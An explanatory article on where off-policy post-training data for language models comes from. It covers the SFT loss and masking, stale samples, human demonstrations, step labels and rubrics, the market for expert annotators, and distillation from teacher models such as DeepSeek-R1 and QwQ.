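# Sources of off-policy training data for language model post-training

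## What off-policy data is and how a model is trained on it

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a vast body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then turns this base model into something people can use, such as an assistant, a solver of mathematical problems, or an agent that operates software. Off-policy data is post-training data that the current version of the model did not produce. People write some of it, stronger models generate much of it, and the rest includes the model's own older outputs, filtered or edited for reuse.

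Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, illustrates the difference between a base model and a post-trained one with the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, because it extends the pattern in its prompt, while a post-trained model answers that the capital is Paris. Post-training uses few examples by the standards of pretraining. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) began with about 10,000, mostly written by people, whereas Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, used about a million, mostly generated by other models.

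### A model as a policy

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a learner acts, collects rewards and adjusts. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation, or state. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that sorts methods by the origin of their data, applies this idea to text. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. A trajectory is one complete output, which can be a few words or hours of tool calls.

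If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ … are the tokens of the output, the policy π gives the whole trajectory a probability that is a product of single steps:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose a model is given the question "What is 17 × 6 − 4?" and each word in the answer "It is 98" is one token. If the model assigns a probability of 0.20 to "It", 0.90 to "is" after "It", and 0.50 to "98" after "It is", it would produce this answer with probability 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.09.

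### The training loss and its mask

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a prompt and a target output and changes the model's weights so that the target becomes more probable, token by token. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, appears in its plainest form in *Aegis* (2025), a paper on tracing errors in systems of several agents. For one example it is:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

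The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens that the model should learn to write and 0 for the others. If the mask is 1 for all three tokens of the answer "It is 98", the loss, using natural logarithms, is 1.609 + 0.105 + 0.693 ≈ 2.408, or −log 0.09. If one round of updates raises the three probabilities to 0.40, 0.95 and 0.60, the loss falls to about 1.48.

Two thirds of the original loss comes from the word "It". If a model tends to start with the number, most of the correction therefore goes to its phrasing and less to its arithmetic. This is common when someone else wrote the target, because the loss doesn't distinguish the writer's habits from the writer's knowledge.

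Masked tokens stay in the context. Masking "It is" reduces the loss to 0.693, but the probability of "98" is still conditioned on those words and remains 0.50. According to Lambert, teams usually mask the prompt so that the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them. In conversations with several turns, some teams train on every assistant reply and others only on the last. Many implementations also divide the summed loss by the number of unmasked tokens, as *CODEBLOCK* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) does, which gives 0.80 for the full three-token answer.

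Deng and colleagues masked far more of each response when training on programs. They kept the loss on only about 6.9% of response tokens, chosen mainly as complete units of code such as an assignment or a return expression. This matched or beat training on every token in five model settings. In a smaller test that trained on equal numbers of tokens, complete units beat scattered single tokens by 11.7 points on average.

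### Off-policy, offline and stale

Zhao and colleagues call training on-policy when the trajectories come from the current policy and off-policy when they come from anywhere else. The same text can therefore be either. "It is 98" is on-policy if the current model has just sampled it, and off-policy if an annotator typed it or last month's version of the model wrote it. The terms are used more loosely in work on preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Lambert notes that "on-policy" there can mean only that the responses came from the same version of the model, such as the checkpoint at which the preference stage began.

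"Offline" training uses a fixed dataset, with no new data collected during training. Most SFT datasets are both offline and off-policy, which is why people confuse the two terms. But a teacher model that writes new solutions each night to the problems its student failed that day supplies off-policy data online. A fixed dataset of 10,000 answers just sampled from the student is offline but still on-policy until the student's first update.

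That update changes the model's weights and therefore its probabilities. Suppose the old policy gave the wrong answer "34" with probability 0.30 and the new one gives it with probability 0.10. The stored file still contains "34" in about three answers out of ten, three times as often as the current model would write it. RL algorithms commonly compensate with an importance ratio, the new probability divided by the old, which is one third in this example.

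Data can also be stale when it doesn't come from a stored file. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that large RL systems often generate text on one group of processors and train on another, and that the model is updated while outputs are still being generated or waiting in a queue. The generation and training software can also assign slightly different probabilities even when both use identical weights, which Lambert describes as a subtler source of mismatch. Working systems therefore only approximate exactly on-policy training.

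How much stale data lowers accuracy depends on how training handles it. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a model of about one billion parameters. Each batch of 256 sampled outputs supplied 32 consecutive updates with eight outputs each, so the last update used data 32 updates old. The on-policy reference run reached 0.526 accuracy. Runs with no correction for staleness reached 0.481 and 0.491 with two random seeds. Weighting by the raw importance ratio gave 0.480 and 0.463, because a few tokens with extreme ratios distorted the updates. Two methods that clip the ratio, which limits its influence when it moves too far from 1, scored between 0.521 and 0.538, with no measurable loss compared with the on-policy run.

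*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports less reassuring results for Qwen3-8B-Base, an eight-billion-parameter model. When the number of updates per batch increased from 4 to 16, average accuracy fell under all three RL algorithms, although 80 to 95% of tokens still passed a test for counting as on-policy under the new weights. The two papers use different models and tasks, so together they don't establish how many times a batch can be safely reused.

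A teacher model's text usually differs much more from what the student would write than a stale sample from the student does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, explains which training methods can use such text. SFT and training on preference pairs need only fixed texts, which can come from any source. Standard on-policy RL algorithms need the learner's own attempts, because their probability ratio corrects for sampling from the learner's old policy, and another model's text was not sampled from that policy.

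### What a record contains

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 150 studies and reports, and treats each data item as a link between a task, some model behaviour, feedback on that behaviour, and information about its origin. For training, this can be written as six fields. The prompt states the task. The context is any other text the model reads but isn't trained to produce, such as earlier turns, a document, a faulty attempt or the result of a tool call. The target is the text on which the loss is computed. The producer field identifies the person or model that produced the target, and the check field records how the target was judged and the verdict. The metadata covers the rest of the item's history, including sampling settings, filters, dates, and whether anyone removed items that overlap with test benchmarks.

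A small change to one field makes a different training example. *MathShikkha* (2026) trained small models on the same Bangla mathematics problems with two targets, either the answer alone or the reasoning followed by the answer. It kept the masking rule the same because a second difference would have hidden the effect of changing the target. The check can also vary. Li and colleagues distinguish feedback on the final answer, one reasoning step, a single action and its effect, and a whole episode.

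The table shows how the question "What is 17 × 6 − 4?" could appear in seven kinds of data. The entries are invented. The wrong answer, 34, comes from subtracting before multiplying.

| Kind of data | Prompt and context (masked) | Target (trained on) | Producer | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answer | The question | "98" | An annotator | A second annotator agrees |
| Teacher trace | The question | "17 × 6 is 102. Taking away 4 leaves 98." | A stronger general model | Often none |
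| Critique | The question and the attempt "34" | "This subtracts before multiplying. The answer is 98." | A person or a critic model | Comparison with the stored answer |
| Filtered sample | The question | "17 × 6 = 102, so 98", the one correct output among eight | An earlier state of the student | Answer matcher: pass |
| Relabelled output | A new question, "What is 17 × (6 − 4)?" | "6 − 4 = 2, and 17 × 2 = 34", formerly a wrong output | An earlier state of the student; a program changed the question | Calculator: pass |
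| Specialist trace | The question | "10 × 6 + 7 × 6 = 102. 102 − 4 = 98. Check: 98 + 4 = 102." | A model trained hard on mathematics | Answer matcher: pass |
| Tool-use transcript | The question, a description of a calculator, and the calculator's result, 98 | The decision to calculate, the call with "17 × 6 − 4", and the final "98" | An agent with access to the tool | Final answer matches |

In the critique row, the mask excludes the error from the loss, so the model has the error in its context but isn't trained to produce it. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) uses an even narrower target. It keeps a wrong response in the context and applies the loss only to a closing verdict that the response is not verified.

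The tool-use row follows the layout in *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (2026), which trained agents for advertising tasks. It computes the loss on a teacher's reasoning, tool calls and final responses, but not on the tools' responses. The student has to learn when to call the calculator, and training it to predict what the calculator returns would be useless or harmful. The paper also divides the loss by the number of unmasked tokens so that long transcripts do not outweigh short ones merely because of their length.

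Metadata is needed to explain a training result. A problem's difficulty, for instance, depends on the model. One model may never solve it, another may always solve it, and a third may succeed often enough to learn from its own attempts. Li and colleagues therefore ask for difficulty to be recorded as a pass rate, along with the model, the sampling settings, the verifier and the date of the estimate. Unless the metadata also records what produced the data and how it was filtered, nobody can tell whether a gain came from better questions, a better teacher or a stricter check.

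### Extending what a model can reach

A capable model can already do the arithmetic in the table, so most of those records would only change the style of its answers. External data matters more when the model would almost never produce the right trajectory itself. Suppose a student solves a hard problem once in 100,000 attempts. If an RL run samples eight attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.00008, so there is almost never a correct attempt to reinforce.

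When a model learns from its own samples, the positive learning signal scales with its probability of success and approaches zero as that probability does. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this gradient starvation. A demonstration supplies a correct trajectory, so the model doesn't have to find one by sampling. Because the loss is logarithmic, the demonstration tokens that the model considers least likely contribute the most to it. A token with probability 0.0001 adds 9.2 to L, while a token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69.

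A language model gives some probability to nearly any token, so Zhao and colleagues ask which pairs of state and next token make up at least a share ε of the model's normal output on a given set of prompts. They call it effective support expansion when training raises pairs from below ε to above it, and policy reshaping when training mainly moves probability among pairs that were already above it. Pairs can also fall below ε, which is one way to describe forgetting. The value of ε is a matter of choice, and the survey offers the scheme as a way to compare methods, not as a standard measurement.

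SFT can do either, depending on what the data adds to a particular model. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a clear example of expansion using the company's internal documents. No pretrained model had been trained on them, so a model of any size could only guess at their contents, however many times it was sampled. Training on text from outside the model can supply the missing facts. Methods that score the student's own outputs then improve its behaviour within the range it has. These include on-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores each token the student generates.

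SFT pulls the model towards the distribution of the training examples, and *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* notes that SFT cannot directly reward a successful behaviour that no example contains. The model also learns to continue prefixes that others wrote, but in use it must continue its own. Thinking Machines likens this mismatch to a novice studying a grandmaster's moves in positions the novice will rarely reach.

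## Answers written and labelled by people

Lambert recalls in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training that people were the only source of good answers and reliable judgements when companies trained the first chat assistants. People supply four main kinds of data. A demonstration is a complete answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. An edit is a model's answer that a person has corrected. A step label marks one step of a model's solution as right or wrong. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging any answer to a given prompt. Demonstrations and edits become SFT targets. Step labels and rubrics usually train or guide a verifier instead, so the person's wording never enters the loss.

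### How a team produces the data

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. Few customers were sending GPT-3 prompts that looked like instructions, so labellers wrote the first ones. They made up arbitrary tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote prompts to fit uses that customers had named when joining the waiting list. Later the team added prompts from customers of an early version of InstructGPT, after removing near-duplicates and personal information and limiting each user to 200 prompts.

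OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared these choices with their own. Candidates also answered some delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the answers from 1 to 7. The rough cut-offs for hiring were 75% agreement and a grade of 6.

The guidelines changed during the project. Labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but in the final evaluation truthfulness and harmlessness came first. When writing answers, labellers worked out what the user probably wanted, skipped prompts that were too unclear, and asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Their answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts that labellers had written and 88 for customers' prompts.

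Teams measure agreement by giving several people the same item. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group that took no screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not visibly make the judgements more consistent. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in training on very few examples, scored agreement between pairs of judges and gave half a point when only one of them called a tie. Crowd workers scored 82% on this measure and the paper's authors 78%. Two careful people can prefer different answers to an open-ended prompt, so much of the disagreement is not due to carelessness.

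The last step is to reject unsuitable answers. Zhou and colleagues, who took many of their examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. Data bought from professional vendors also needs checking. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of open models, notes that data from different vendors led to markedly different model performance.

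### How many demonstrations a model needs

InstructGPT's training set had 12,725 prompts with demonstrations. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The smaller model had also learned from rankings through RL, so the result doesn't measure the effect of the demonstrations alone. Ouyang and colleagues tested that effect more directly by training GPT-3 on only the demonstrations, and training separate copies on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. The model trained on demonstrations did slightly better on customers' prompts. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up about 18% of customers' requests.

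LIMA used only 1,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues wrote 200, selected 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model and asked crowd workers to compare its answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. The workers rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a same-sized model trained on Alpaca, an early model-written dataset of 52,000 examples. In a test with a smaller model and 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, filtering for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

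Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with people. Their evidence supports this for general chat, where raters respond strongly to format, but is weaker for behaviour that few examples cover. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples involved toxic or malicious requests, and the model responded safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

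Meta reached a similar view of quality while training Llama 2. Its results improved when it set aside millions of examples from other datasets and used a few thousand better ones from its own vendors. It stopped collecting these examples once it had 27,540. When researchers compared 180 human answers with samples from the fine-tuned model, the model's answers were often competitive. Meta therefore moved its annotation effort to comparing outputs, and collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. Once a model writes about as well as its annotators, it learns little from another of their answers, but it can still learn from their choice between two answers.

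Models have since taken over most of the writing. Lambert judges that generated data "has largely won" for instruction tuning, though it became dependable only with models of GPT-4's class. People still seed new skills and decide what data to collect. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10 per prompt and a model's label less than a cent, yet leading companies still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. Model labels are less noisy than human ones but can repeat the same bias across a whole dataset.

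### Edits and step labels

Editing a model's answer is a compromise between writing one and judging one. Most of the text stays as the model wrote it, so the training loss comes mainly from the corrections. For the image-understanding part of Llama 3, Meta built a small set of answers that people or its best models had rewritten and verified, which suggests that models were already taking over some of this work too. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training on this set significantly improved human ratings without lowering benchmark scores.

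The largest dataset of step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Labellers marked 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral in 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 competition problems. The researchers trained a verifier on these labels and used it to pick one of 1,860 solutions to each test problem. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a verifier trained only on whether final answers were correct. Choosing the most common answer was correct for 69.6%.

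Many reasoning pipelines now check only whether the final answer matches a stored one. This needs no labeller, but it misses reasoning errors that labelling each step would catch. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read ten solutions with correct final answers from a Gemma model and judged four of them fundamentally flawed. In one counting problem, the model counted some cases twice and still arrived at the correct total of 9. Ten solutions are too few to estimate how often this happens.

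### Worked solutions as targets for long reasoning

A person asked to factorise 8,051 might write "8,051 = 90² − 7² = 83 × 97". This is correct and easy to check, but it omits how the person found 90 and 7. They may have tried small divisors, given up, noticed that 90² is 8,100, and seen that the difference of 49 is also a square. SFT on the short solution trains a model to write "90² − 7²" straight after the question, without first writing out a search. The model can reduce its loss by memorising the line, which will not help it factorise other numbers.

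Reasoning models write long traces in which they try approaches, check results and backtrack. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could write such traces deliberately. Volunteers who had competed in mathematics contests solved 50 problems and recorded their thinking in detail. The team then revised the solutions three times, first adding headings such as "But wait..." to mark obstacles, then adding a stage for trying special cases, and finally putting the steps in the order in which someone might discover them. They made the last revision because they had noticed that people write up a solution after finding it, and often state a conclusion before the steps that support it.

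The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, on each version. For comparison, they used 50 solutions that QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote for the same problems. The human solutions averaged about 2,700 to 3,200 tokens and the QwQ traces about 3,400. The test consisted of 256 competition problems, with 64 attempts at each.

| Data given to Qwen2.5-32B | Average accuracy of one attempt | Accuracy of the majority answer |
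|---|---|---|
| 20 QwQ traces in the prompt, no training | 5.38% | 13.28% |
| 50 human solutions, range over four versions | 3.88–5.51% | 10.94–15.23% |
| The fourth version after editing by a model, two methods | 7.82–10.03% | 15.62–17.97% |
| 4,953 solutions from a model without long reasoning | 11.49% | 14.45% |
| 50 QwQ traces with correct answers | 19.29% | 33.59% |
| 50 QwQ traces with wrong answers | 21.21% | 33.59% |

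The model performed about as well after training on human solutions as it had with examples in the prompt. The headings did not help. Removing the ten most common phrases of the "but wait" type from the QwQ traces barely lowered accuracy, to 18.70%, so the model was evidently learning something deeper than these phrases. Training on thousands of solutions from a model without long reasoning worked far less well than training on 50 QwQ traces, so it is not enough for the text to be written by a model.

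Several people wrote the human solutions, and Du and colleagues suspect that their differing styles made a set of 50 hard to learn from. QwQ and the student are both Qwen models, which may have made QwQ's traces unusually easy for the student to learn from. The same traces did not produce the effect in versions of the student with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The result therefore shows that such traces are difficult to write by hand, but not that writing them is impossible.

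Chandra and colleagues found a smaller gap on ordinary, shorter solutions. They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on MATH, a set of competition problems. It reached 17% accuracy when trained on human solutions, 23% on correct solutions from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, and 19% on that model's wrong solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with 594 examples of each type, accuracy was 29%, 38% and 40%, in the same order. They attribute these results to the larger model's text being closer to what the smaller model would write. At the start of training on MATH, the smaller model's loss was about 0.57 on the larger model's solutions and 0.86 on the human ones.

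To test this, they had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail. The small student's accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20%. A nine-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 30% to 37%, higher than with the larger model's own correct solutions. But the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the base model than the originals, so a more uniform style may also have contributed. Correctness still matters, since the small student's accuracy fell to 8% when the researchers trained it entirely on solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas.

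How clear people find a solution is a poor guide to how well a model learns from it. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared four kinds of reasoning trace as training data for four models. Raw traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 gave the best results in three of the four models, but participants rated them the least interpretable. Asking annotators to write more clearly may therefore not make their solutions better training targets.

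Human solutions can contain ideas that a model would not find by itself. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, collected 417 competition problems that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 32 attempts. Training the model directly on people's solutions made it worse. Mendes and colleagues instead gave each solution to a copy of the model and had it rewrite the solution with the missing steps filled in. For models that already reason at length, the model being trained proposes each token, and the copy that has the solution replaces the token only if it assigns it too low a probability. This preserves more of the trained model's habits of checking and correcting.

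When a model rewrites a solution with the answer already available, it can force the derivation to reach that answer. Mendes and colleagues therefore built a second reference model that received only the key intermediate results, and trained the student away from the leaps this model favoured. With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, the method raised the chance that at least one of 128 attempts was correct by up to 31%. Giving the model only the final answer and asking it to explain did not work on these problems, so the expert's intermediate steps mattered. Expert solutions can cost more than $1,000 each, so it is worthwhile to get more out of each one.

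People may need to write much less for tasks that follow a fixed procedure. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), a model wrote the reasoning after receiving a description of the pattern that a task requires. On two such tasks, models trained with SFT on this data and then RL did about as well as models trained the same way on a human-written set ten times larger.

### From writing answers to writing rubrics

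Automated tests can often check software, but not a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work is, according to 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). It follows a contractor under the pseudonym Katya, who lost her marketing work to AI and joined a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people there were inventing prompts, writing an ideal answer to each, and listing in detail what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

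Suppose a tenant asks whether they can end a lease early. A lawyer might write a rubric that gives 3 points for finding the break clause, 3 for stating the notice period and 2 for warning the tenant not to withhold rent, and deducts 4 for citing a law that doesn't exist. An answer with the clause and the warning but no notice period scores 5 out of 8. A demonstration gives the student model one answer to imitate, while a judging model can apply the rubric to thousands of answers, including ones the student has just produced. The student can also learn from the lawyer's expertise without copying the lawyer's phrasing. However, the score covers only what the lawyer thought to list, so an answer loses no points for an error the lawyer didn't foresee.

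### The expert market in 2026

The workforce includes coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes many who have lost their jobs or cannot find enough work, and others who do the tasks alongside full-time jobs. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

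Those are the headline rates, and pay for similar work varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertised rates from the platforms' public job boards. In early December 2026, the typical rate for law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 a day each, or roughly three hours' work at the $45 rate in the advertisement that first led Katya to the company. Hours are also unreliable, and her first project stopped two days after she joined.

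The companies that supply these workers to AI developers have grown quickly. Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, reached nearly $1 billion in gross annualised revenue from AI training, up from $550 million in January and at most $10 million a year earlier, according to The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Nieva (2026) reported in *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* that Mercor was seeking $500 million from investors in July 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of the year before.

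### Pasted answers

People paid to write sometimes paste in a chatbot's answer. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) gave workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a summarising task and estimated from their keystrokes and text that 33 to 46% had used a language model. This was a low-paid crowd task, so the figure is weak evidence of how often vetted experts do the same.

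When an annotator pastes in a chatbot's answer, human data becomes teacher data from an unknown model, possibly one weaker than the model in training. The producer field in the record is then false, and a comparison between human and model-written answers becomes partly a comparison between two models. Agreement checks can miss the problem or even give it a higher score, because two annotators who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree. Mercor required Katya to install monitoring software before she started. Keystroke records can reveal a block of pasted text, but they are much less useful for catching someone who retypes the chatbot's answer.

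## Answers and reasoning written by a teacher model

Most teams that train on a teacher model's answers do so openly, unlike annotators who secretly paste in a chatbot's answers. The team sends a stronger model a list of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Lambert points out that "distillation", the usual name for this, has two meanings. In the technical sense, which dates from work by Hinton and colleagues in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities. In everyday use, it means training a weaker model on a stronger model's text, which requires only the teacher's replies.

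### From questions to training examples

A team can collect human-written questions from contests and forums, or have a model draw questions from documents such as textbooks or invent them from a template. The teacher then answers each question one or more times. The team puts the answers into one format, drops any too long for the student's context, removes duplicate questions and any that overlap with benchmarks, and runs SFT on the rest.

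Formatting errors in a teacher's answers can sharply lower the student's scores if they aren't cleaned up. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tried Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus as a teacher in *OpenThoughts*, a study of how to build reasoning datasets. The model often left out the tag that the scoring software uses to find the start of a program, so its own programs scored close to zero. The student trained on its answers to programming questions averaged 0.5% on programming tests, probably because it had learned to leave out the tag too. Li and colleagues list other habits that a student can pick up from a teacher's traces, including how the teacher breaks up a problem, how it expresses doubt and when it stops.

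Removing benchmark overlap keeps a student from scoring well on questions it saw in training. Guha and colleagues discarded a training question if it shared a run of 13 tokens with a test question, or if a character-level comparison found the two at least 75% alike. They tuned this rule on 3,092 questions taken from benchmarks, some reworded or reformatted, and 3,000 new ones. The rule missed 12 of the benchmark questions and wrongly discarded 1.4% of the new ones. The rewording was light, with synonyms and renamed variables, so these results are weaker evidence of how well the rule catches a problem that reuses the idea of a test question in entirely different words.

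### Why training on samples approximates the teacher

Let q be the teacher's probabilities for what comes next and p the student's. Averaged over many samples from the teacher, the SFT loss is the cross-entropy H(q, p) = −Σ q(z) log p(z), where z runs over the possible continuations. Lambert splits it into two parts:

H(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The first part, the teacher's entropy, measures how varied the teacher's output is and does not depend on the student. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero only when the two are equal. Lowering the loss on the teacher's samples therefore moves the student towards the teacher's distribution.

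Suppose that after "17 × 6" the teacher writes "is" with probability 0.6, "=" with 0.3 and "equals" with 0.1, while the student's probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The cross-entropy of about 1.303 is the sum of the teacher's entropy (0.898) and the divergence (0.405), and training can remove only the divergence.

With the teacher's probabilities, the student would learn all three numbers from one example. A text file contains only the token the teacher sampled. If the teacher sampled "is", the loss is 1.609, and the update makes "=" less likely, even though the teacher would have written "=" three times in ten. Over many examples these errors average out for common phrases. But a long trace soon reaches a point that occurs nowhere else in the dataset, where the student sees only one continuation and learns nothing about the alternatives. *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026)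 makes this objection and adds a second: the student gets the same kind of signal from the teacher's weak steps as from its strong ones, even where the student would have done better by itself.

Drawing several answers to each question recovers some of the lost variety. Sampling settings and filters also change what the student imitates, since it can match only the distribution of the replies in the training data. Text has the practical advantage that it can pass between any two models, while matching probabilities token by token requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens. Lambert notes that this requirement is one reason token-by-token matching has thrived inside a single company's family of models.

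Because of the order of q and p in the divergence, the penalty is large wherever the teacher often writes text to which the student assigns very low probability. SFT therefore pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write. A small student may then use much of its limited capacity to imitate patterns that it cannot put to use.

### From Alpaca to DeepSeek-R1

Wang and colleagues established the generation pipeline in *Self-Instruct*, published in December 2022. They started with 175 human-written tasks, used GPT-3 to generate about 52,000 more instructions with answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own output. In March 2023, a Stanford team used a similar method to train Alpaca, with one of OpenAI's stronger models as the teacher and Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA as the student. Generating the data cost less than $500.

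Many imitations followed, and some appeared to come close to ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published that May, Gudibande and colleagues trained imitation models that crowd workers rated highly, but that closed little of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks the imitation data did not cover well. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style more than its knowledge. Using a better base model helped more than adding imitation data. To give the student more to learn from, Microsoft trained Orca, published in June, on millions of step-by-step explanations from GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

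DeepSeek's release of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 changed what people expected of teacher data. The company fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples made with R1, and did no RL on them. DeepSeek also ran large-scale RL directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then solved 47.0% of the problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. The version distilled from R1 solved 72.6%.

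This is compatible with the 2023 finding, because both the training data and the base models were different. R1's traces include the attempts, checks and corrections between question and answer, which ChatGPT's short replies had left out, and the newer base models had already learned far more mathematics. Li and colleagues argue that a few demonstrations can bring out strong behaviour only if the skill is already within the base model's reach. The datasets had also grown. Lambert estimates that Alpaca has about 10 million tokens, or some 200 per example. OpenThoughts3, which Guha and colleagues released in June 2025, has about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per example.

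### What OpenThoughts3 tested

DeepSeek published its distilled models but not their training data, so other groups had to work out which parts of the recipe mattered. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments. In the main series, they trained the same student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 31,600 examples per run. They scored each trained model on eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science, and reserved four more for the final evaluation.

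The team worked through the pipeline one stage at a time, carrying the best option from each stage into the next. This kept the search manageable but could miss better combinations of choices. For instance, the team made nearly every choice about questions using answers from DeepSeek-R1, and compared teachers only at the last stage.

The choice of questions greatly affected the students' scores. Among 27 sources of programming questions, all with answers written by R1, students trained on the best source scored 17.2 points higher on average than those trained on the worst. Whether people or models wrote the questions mattered less. Students averaged 58.8% on mathematics after training on the best model-written set and 58.5% after training on the best human-written one. Adding more sources to the mixture mostly lowered the scores.

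Picking hard questions from a good source helped further. For programming, the team asked GPT-4o-mini to rate each question's difficulty and kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, it kept the questions that a small OpenAI model answered at greatest length. In mathematics, this raised the overall average to 41.9%, from 35.2% with randomly chosen questions. Even a fairly weak model can roughly judge difficulty. R1 answered more than 75% of the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated easiest and less than 57% of those it rated hardest.

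The next experiments tested how many answers to draw for each question. Every run used 31,600 examples, so more answers per question meant fewer questions. With 16 answers each, a run used only about 1,975 questions. The table gives the students' average scores, in per cent, over the eight benchmarks.

| Training data | 1 answer per question | 4 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, exact duplicates removed | 41.7 | 39.2 | 40.1 |
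| Programming, duplicates kept | 39.8 | 41.2 | 41.3 |
| Science, exact duplicates removed | 35.0 | 35.8 | 36.2 |

Moving from one answer per question to 16 lowered the student's score by 1.6 points in mathematics but raised it by 1.5 in programming and 1.2 in science, with standard errors of about half a point. Four answers per question ranks first for mathematics in the paper's main text, but one ranks first in its full results, which are used here. Seeing only a sixteenth of the questions therefore did little harm at worst. Good questions run out sooner than a teacher's answers do, so a team can use repeated sampling to make a dataset up to 16 times as large. The paper's team used 16 answers per question in every subject and did not discard wrong ones, because no answer filter clearly beat keeping everything.

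The team then replaced R1 with QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba. The student's average rose from 42.3% to 44.2% with programming questions, from 41.6% to 44.2% with mathematics and from 35.9% to 39.1% with science. The appendix lists lower R1 results for programming and mathematics, 38.0% and 40.6%, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

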